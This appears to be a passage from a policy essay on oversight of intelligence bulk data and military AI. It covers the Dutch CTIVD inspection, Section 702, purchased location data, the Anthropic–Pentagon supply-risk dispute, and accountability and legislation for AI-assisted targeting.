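The 2024 act also introduced a warrant for datasets that an agency examines on another organisation's computers without keeping a copy. Rules that covered only data in an agency's possession would not apply to this kind of access, including when the data stays in someone else's cloud.

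### What Dutch inspectors found

The Netherlands has published an unusually detailed inspection of bulk data. Its 2017 intelligence act gives the services a duty of care for the quality of their algorithms and models, and bars them from taking measures against a person based solely on an automated analysis. A temporary act with further rules on bulk datasets took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025).

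The inspectors belong to the CTIVD, the committee that reviews the civilian service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD). The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) followed datasets from their arrival on the services' computers to their destruction. The inspectors searched the systems themselves, interviewed staff and used risk to choose some datasets for closer study.

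Dutch rules sort bulk datasets into three levels, depending mainly on how much they reveal about people's identity, location, contacts and private messages:

| Access level | Who may use the data | Latest date for reviewing whether to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Employees who need it for their work | 36 months |
| Restricted | Approved teams, for up to a year at a time, and certain job groups | 24 months |
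| Strictly restricted | As above, but teams may only look up details that a team head has approved | 12 months |

The review dates apply to data from the services' general powers, which include buying data and receiving it from informants or foreign partners. Data from hacking, agents or wiretaps has a fixed limit of 18 months. A minister can extend that limit by a year at a time, but the CTIVD can overrule the extension. The inspectors found that datasets from the general powers were more often in the restricted levels, so the more sensitive data frequently had the weaker time limits. They recommended basing the rules on how far the data intrudes on people's lives rather than on how a service acquired it.

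Several employees had access to restricted or strictly restricted data without the necessary permission, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves. Their logs recorded who had requested which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to it at the time, because permissions had changed and staff had moved between departments. The logs also did not distinguish searches from later use of the results.

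The findings on automated analysis were milder. The CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it examined, and it judged the services' use of data in intelligence investigations proportionate. However, these cases involved looking up specific details, such as the owner of a phone number, which is much easier to check than software that searches passenger records for unknown threats. The inspectors published no recall, false positive rate or other measure of error, so their finding does not show that a predictive model works.

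An earlier CTIVD inspection, *Automated OSINT* (2022), reviewed tools that search open sources automatically and covered the services' duties on reliability and accuracy. No inspection body seems to have published measured error rates for an intelligence service's own model.

The most important finding for AI concerned work that supports intelligence without directly producing it, such as improving models or applications. Some departments used bulk datasets for such work without applying the access levels, time limits or data-reduction rules. The CTIVD ruled this unlawful, although it accepted that limiting access to a small group of staff gave reasonable protection in practice. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, concludes that the services "appear to be training their own AI — with our data".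 That may be right, but the CTIVD's phrase "improving models" could also cover testing.

The difference matters because engineers need realistic data to measure a model's errors. A law that forbids all such use protects the people in the dataset but makes it harder to find out whom the model wrongly flags. The CTIVD suggested a separate legal basis for support work, with its own safeguards, which seems better than a ban or the informal exemption the services had given themselves.

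In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), ministers accepted most of the 13 recommendations in whole or in part. They apparently did not accept the one for a framework to decide when to assess several datasets together. In answers to parliament, the government attributed many of the problems to weak technical management and promised to address them in the coming revision of the law.

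### Records an inspector needs

Suppose an inspector wants to know why software flagged a certain phone on 3 March. Engineers may have retrained the model since then, and the service may have added or deleted records in the database. To explain the flag, the service would need to have kept several kinds of evidence from that day. The last column of the table shows how far the Dutch inspection got with each.

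| Record | What an inspector can check with it | Dutch inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Query, or model version and threshold | Whether the same input gives the same result | Studied lookups, found no improper algorithms |
| Data used, and where it came from | Whether the service could lawfully use it and whether it was correct | Recommended better tracing of data into finished reports |
| Error rates on similar data | How often such a result is wrong | None published |
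| Logs of access, use and permissions | Who acted on the result, and whether they were allowed to | Could not reliably establish permission |
| Discarded results | How many alerts were false and what the software missed | Did not assess |

Tracing data into the reports that use it (data lineage) would show which facts in an intelligence report depend on which bulk dataset, and would let the service find every report that relied on a faulty record.

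Discarded results are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model flags 1,000 phones, and analysts dismiss 900 of them and use the other 100 in reports. If the service deletes the dismissed alerts, an inspector will find only the 100 that were used, and the model will appear to have been right every time instead of one time in ten.

Keeping those 900 alerts would leave the names of wrongly flagged people in an intelligence database. The CTIVD criticised the services for keeping some raw data far too long after filtering it out. For each alert, the service could instead keep only the model version, the score and the reason for dismissal, without a name or phone number. That would be enough to calculate precision, but not to find out why the model had misjudged a particular person. To investigate such errors, the service could keep a small random sample of alerts in full, under the inspectors'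 control and with a deletion date.

Deletion can also remove the evidence of a breach. The inspectors found that the MIVD had unlawfully kept bulk data that nobody was managing, and they could not tell which datasets it came from. The MIVD destroyed the data during the inspection. This ended the intrusion but probably also made it impossible to find out whose data it was.

### Section 702 after its expiry

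The main American dispute over stored communications concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It allows agencies to obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. When one of these foreigners writes to an American, the agency gets the American's messages too. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure shows how often such information appears in the briefing, but not how much of it the agencies could have obtained another way.

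Reformers want the FBI to get a probable-cause warrant before it accesses Americans' information in this material. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that they held out for this in April 2026, when Congress extended the law by only ten days. In June, the House failed to pass another short extension the day before the law was due to expire (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

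Collection did not have to stop, because a court approves the surveillance for a year at a time and companies must comply until that approval runs out, even if the law has expired. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that on 20 November Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office in January.

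Requiring a warrant for searches would protect an American whose name an FBI agent types into the database. It might not protect Americans whose messages turn up when a model ranks every stored message by how suspicious it seems and shows the agent the top hundred, because nobody would have searched for them. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a warrant whenever a system reveals an American's messages, even if nobody searched for that person.

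### Data that governments buy

An agency may not need Section 702 or a warrant if it can buy the data from a company. Phone apps pass location records to advertisers and data brokers, usually without names. But very few people share both a home and a workplace, so software can often identify a phone's owner from where the phone is at night and during the day.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought. Its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its purchased location data, and had received that permission five times in two and a half years. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections,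 but not the contents of their communications.

The figure of five refers to approved searches, not people. One approved search could cover a single phone or everyone who attended a demonstration, and a model that scored the whole database every night might need only one approval.

The 2016 Pentagon manual treats information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", a category that the Department of Defense (2016) described as one of the least intrusive to collect. That description suits a newspaper subscription better than a year-long record of someone's movements. The CTIVD found that Dutch services similarly sometimes classified purchased data, and even data that had briefly been for sale online, as publicly accessible. Some such data is stolen. The CTIVD did not consider the classification unlawful, but said that it reveals little about how intrusive the data is.

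The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. In May 2024 the director of national intelligence issued a framework that requires agencies to identify sensitive purchases and add safeguards. A later director could withdraw the framework, and no federal statute appears to impose a general warrant requirement on such purchases.

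### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These gaps in the law were central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models used in the Maven Smart System. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused on 26 February.

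Amodei argued in a public statement that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He also said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It argued that the law sets the limits and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. This argument is serious because a company's managers are not accountable to voters, and officers need to know that they won't lose their software during an operation because a supplier interprets a contract differently.

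The contract's wording matters even if both sides want to avoid mass surveillance, because they could mean different things by the term. If an agency bought the location records of 100 million Americans and had a model score them all, Anthropic would probably call that mass surveillance. The Pentagon could regard it as lawful analysis of publicly available information, especially if officers looked at only a few hundred results. Under that reading, a contract that permits "any lawful use" would allow it.

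On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The designation ended Anthropic's own sales and also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk under a 2018 procurement law, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was such a risk.

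Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also says the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

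A victory for Anthropic would not decide whether the Pentagon may use a model to analyze purchased records of Americans. The case concerns how the government treats a supplier, and Anthropic's terms apply only to its own models, so the Pentagon could use another company's model for the same work. A supplier may also be unable to see what a customer does on a classified network. Microsoft could not see what Unit 8200 was doing with its recordings even in Microsoft's own commercial cloud. Only legislation could set a limit that applied to every model and give inspectors the right to check compliance.

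## Who answers for a machine's conclusion in a military operation?

Neither an inspector nor a supplier's contract settles who is responsible when an armed force acts on a wrong result. Suppose an air force bombs a clinic that its target database lists as a supply depot. The building was a depot until two years ago, when the enemy's army left and doctors moved in. Six people or organisations contributed to the strike, and each can defend what they did.

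| Who | What they did | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Recorded the depot correctly and never returned to it | Thousands of records are waiting, and planners should check a record's age |
| Model developer | Built a detector that found the building | The contract asked for buildings, not for what people do in them |
| Platform supplier | Displayed the record and ranked it near the top | The customer chose the data and the ranking rules |
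| Analyst | Confirmed that the coordinates matched the building | The instructions asked for nothing more |
| Legal adviser | Approved an attack on a supply depot | An enemy supply depot is a lawful target |
| Commander | Ordered the strike | Specialists had approved every part of the file |

Everyone checked their own part and relied on somebody else to know whether the building was still a depot. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Software involves even more people, including some at companies that may never learn which targets their products helped to choose. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief made a sworn statement about xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a government version had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96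 hours". xAI's engineers probably couldn't tell whether any of those targets was a clinic.

The usual answer is that a commander has the same duty whether the advice comes from a sergeant or a program. ABC 17 News reports that much of the legal framework for military AI comes from existing law on who is responsible for a decision. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that humans make the final strike decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

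This reply rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't make the commander guilty of every mistake. Commanders must act reasonably on the information they have, so one who reasonably trusted a false record may have broken no rule. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, even if a court can punish nobody. Commanders also answer for earlier choices, such as how many targets a cell must process in an hour, and one whose order leaves reviewers 72 seconds per target can hardly blame them for missing the clinic.

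In the Minab case, an outdated record led American forces to bomb a school. Just Security argues that Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and commanders shared the duty to verify the target. US doctrine requires targeting officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, rather than accept a database label. A military lawyer takes part at each level of command, but a legal review based on the same outdated record would not have revealed the mistake.

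Responsibility is harder to establish for suppliers. Bo (2026), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, puts most of it on the military user in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. She writes that such platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would breach the duty to take precautions. That seems right if the user knew about these functions. But the supplier could make the check for old data compulsory from the start, and it usually knows the software's weaknesses better than the user does.

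Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* also calls on companies to specify what personal data their military products may process, on what legal basis and under whose oversight.

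### The duty to verify a target

The main rules on checking targets are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

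Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and to warn civilians beforehand when circumstances permit. A programmer who trained a detector two years earlier has hardly planned or decided on an attack, so the article does not clearly apply to model developers.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. These three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. Just Security treats the duties in Article 57 as binding custom, and the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

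Countries still disagree about whether an attack is lawful when the attacker honestly mistakes a civilian target for a military one. On a strict reading, the target must actually be military, so bombing a clinic breaks the law whatever the commander believed. The American position is that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough. A commander who relied on a two-year-old record might meet that standard during a sudden battle but would probably fail it after months of planning.

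"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A launcher about to fire leaves little time for checks, while a clinic can still be checked tomorrow. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that uses AI to attack faster can't excuse skipping precautions by citing a lack of time. This is convincing when the army sets the deadline itself, as it does for most fixed buildings, but less so when the enemy sets it, because a slower check could let a launcher fire on a city.

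### When the evidence is a score

The treaty gives no percentage at which a target counts as verified. It does require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, and a similar rule protects buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. Taken literally, these rules would bar attacks based on any score below 100 percent, because such a score leaves some doubt. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. That reading is more workable, but it is still unclear whether an officer could attack on a score of 90 percent.

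Advocates of scoring could reply that human judgments are also uncertain and that a number at least makes the uncertainty visible. Human Rights Watch objects that the law requires a judgment about a particular person or object in its context, which a statistical inference can't replace. An officer who can't see how the software reached its result can't test that result.

A score is useful evidence if it is calibrated and measures something relevant to the legal question. A detector's score for "launcher" comes close to answering that question, because a launcher is a military object by its nature. Lavender's score measured how much a person resembled known militants, which is less relevant to whether that person may be attacked. A score for "building" has almost no bearing on whether the building is a clinic.

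Even a good score needs checking against other evidence. Suppose a calibrated detector gives a vehicle an 80 percent chance of being a launcher, or odds of 4 to 1. An analyst then searches for a type of radio signal that accompanies 70 percent of launchers but only 5 percent of other vehicles. Finding the signal would raise the odds to 56 to 1, or about 98 percent, while not finding it would lower them to about 1.3 to 1, or 56 percent. Just looking at the detector's box again would barely change the odds.

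Verification needs at least one check that could show the target was misidentified, and an officer willing to cancel the attack if it does. The required probability of a correct identification depends on the consequences of acting on it. A 56 percent probability might justify another drone flight but would be a poor basis for bombing a vehicle that could be a bus.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

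Breaking the rules on precautions is not automatically a war crime. Just Security explains that under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. An officer who believed that the school in Minab was part of a naval base did not intend to attack a school. In any case, neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

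According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But this offence would not normally apply to a civilian who maintains a database or an engineer at a software company.

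Bo takes a harsher view. She agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She writes that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that those responsible had at least consciously accepted the risk of attacking civilians.

The disagreement is largely about whether knowingly taking such a risk counts as intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general definition of intent is narrower. Neither analysis covers CNN's later report that officials bypassed warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. If that report is right, it strengthens Bo's case, though a warning that a record is old is weaker evidence than a warning that the building is a school.

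### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

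The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The table shows how these definitions would probably apply.

| Arrangement | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
| A missile searches an area and attacks any launcher it detects | Autonomous weapon; senior officials must review it before development and again before use, unless an exception applies |
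| A missile homes in on a launcher that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous weapon; it needs testing but normally no senior review |
| Software lists 1,000 targets and a person approves each in 20 seconds | Probably not covered, unless the software counts as part of a weapon |

The software in the last row could contribute to far more deaths than the missile in the first. Whether the software is part of a weapon is debatable. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them, and the Maven Smart System does both. General Donahue, one of its early users, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. But even if a lawyer established that, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and still avoid the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that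 no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and the Pentagon's targeting procedures, but it may not have to meet the directive's specific requirements for design and testing. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), no federal law clearly stops an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

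### The bills in Congress

Section 1524 of the House version of the annual defence bill for 2027 would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. These would include software for developing targets and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that ordinary planning involves many specialists who check one another, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

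Section 1647 of the Senate version covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, ensure it complied with the law, and understand the situation in which the system was operating. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk levels, each with its own requirements for human judgment. It would also have to train personnel to question and override the software.

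On 17 July 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. For the Act's first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

This is the most concrete proposal, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. Staff reportedly entered the school into Maven themselves, so it may not have counted as an AI-generated target. The false record in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database was also a non-AI source, so checking against it could have met the requirement. A better rule would require recent evidence that did not come from the record under review.

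Just Security finds that the Senate proposals don't specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. The proposals focus on the final decision to use force, although software can introduce errors much earlier, for example when it develops a target or analyzes a person's routine. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

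The House and Senate negotiate a single text of the defence bill, normally for a vote in December or January, so any of these sections may change or disappear.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

All these proposals were already before Congress when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House that can hold hearings but has no power to vote on legislation. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses:

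- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Oliverio reported that critics' concerns went beyond autonomous weapons. Witnesses warned that people also have less time to intervene when AI identifies and recommends targets. Human Rights Watch had already called in June for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states agree on rules and safeguards.

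The witness list included no current Pentagon official and nobody from a company that supplies targeting software, so the people who run these systems could not be questioned. Retired officers have made the case for AI elsewhere. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favours using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it.

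Deptula's distinction is clear when a person has time to reject a recommendation, but much less so when software has chosen and ranked the options and an officer has only a few seconds to approve one. A moratorium would prevent mistakes that AI causes, but also end uses that might protect civilians, such as searching for schools near a target. A ban on attacks based solely on a machine's finding would preserve those uses, but only if officers did the extra checks properly.

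### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. It is not legally binding, but it covers more than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it commit themselves to:

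- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- test systems throughout their working lives
- train personnel to guard against automation bias
- keep the methods and data sources open to audit by their own defence staff.

The declaration set up no outside body to check whether states do any of this. Human Rights Watch criticises this and similar declarations for using abstract language about "responsibility", which it thinks could obscure duties states already have under international law.

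A UN group of experts in Geneva has spent years discussing a possible binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's draft combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the role of humans in the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so software that proposes targets for a person to approve would probably fall outside any agreement.

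States discussed the wider military use of AI separately in June 2026, in informal exchanges that the UN General Assembly had requested in resolution 80/58. Governments could compare positions there but were not negotiating a treaty. The UN has divided the subject much as the Pentagon has. Its rules for autonomous weapons are more developed, while there is little agreement on software that supplies targets to people.

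### Accreditation and testing

A commander can't predict what a system will do without knowing how it performed in tests. In August 2024, NGA announced a scheme to accredit AI models that analyse imagery. Each model has to meet criteria for a "model card", a document that typically describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. Whitworth announced on 21 May 2025 that the agency had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and one developed by another intelligence organisation. That was a small number for an agency that keeps many models, though the total may well be higher now.

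Accreditation also has to keep up with retraining. NGA's GAMBLER system produces new models in the field so quickly that a central office could hardly review each one before soldiers use it. The office could instead accredit the training procedure and a short test that every new model must pass. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, so the test would also need local images.

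Testing the model alone would still leave out the people who use it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests show little about how systems behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy or how much people rely on them. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. The comparison makes sense, but for software that recommends targets, the fairer test would compare people using it with people working without it.

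### Logs, incident reports and investigations

After a strike, investigators first need to know whether AI had any part in it. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon could not determine whether it had used AI in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians. A useful log would therefore record, for each target:

- the age of the record and the version of each model that processed it
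- every warning that the software displayed, and who dismissed it
- what evidence each reviewer opened, and for how long
- who approved the target, and when.

Such a log would probably settle whether officials at Minab ignored warnings or never received any from Maven. Storage is no obstacle, since a log of 5,000 targets a day at 2 kilobytes each would take up 10 megabytes a day. Bo suggests keeping decision records on a blockchain, which would make it easy to detect if an officer rewrote a log after a strike, but would not stop the officer from entering something false at the time.

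Incident reports can help other units avoid the same mistake. The Senate's defence bill would create a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI, and the House version has a similar reporting programme. Just Security points out that few of the Senate proposals require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on software. If Maven worked as designed at Minab, a repository limited to technical failures might contain no entry for that strike. Harm should therefore prompt a report whether or not the software malfunctioned.

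The United States also has a duty to investigate. According to Just Security, customary law and the Pentagon's own rules require an investigation when there is a credible allegation of a serious violation, even if nobody has confirmed it. The Pentagon needs staff for this work, and it has cut most of its civilian-harm teams. Congress requires it to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian casualties. The Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*
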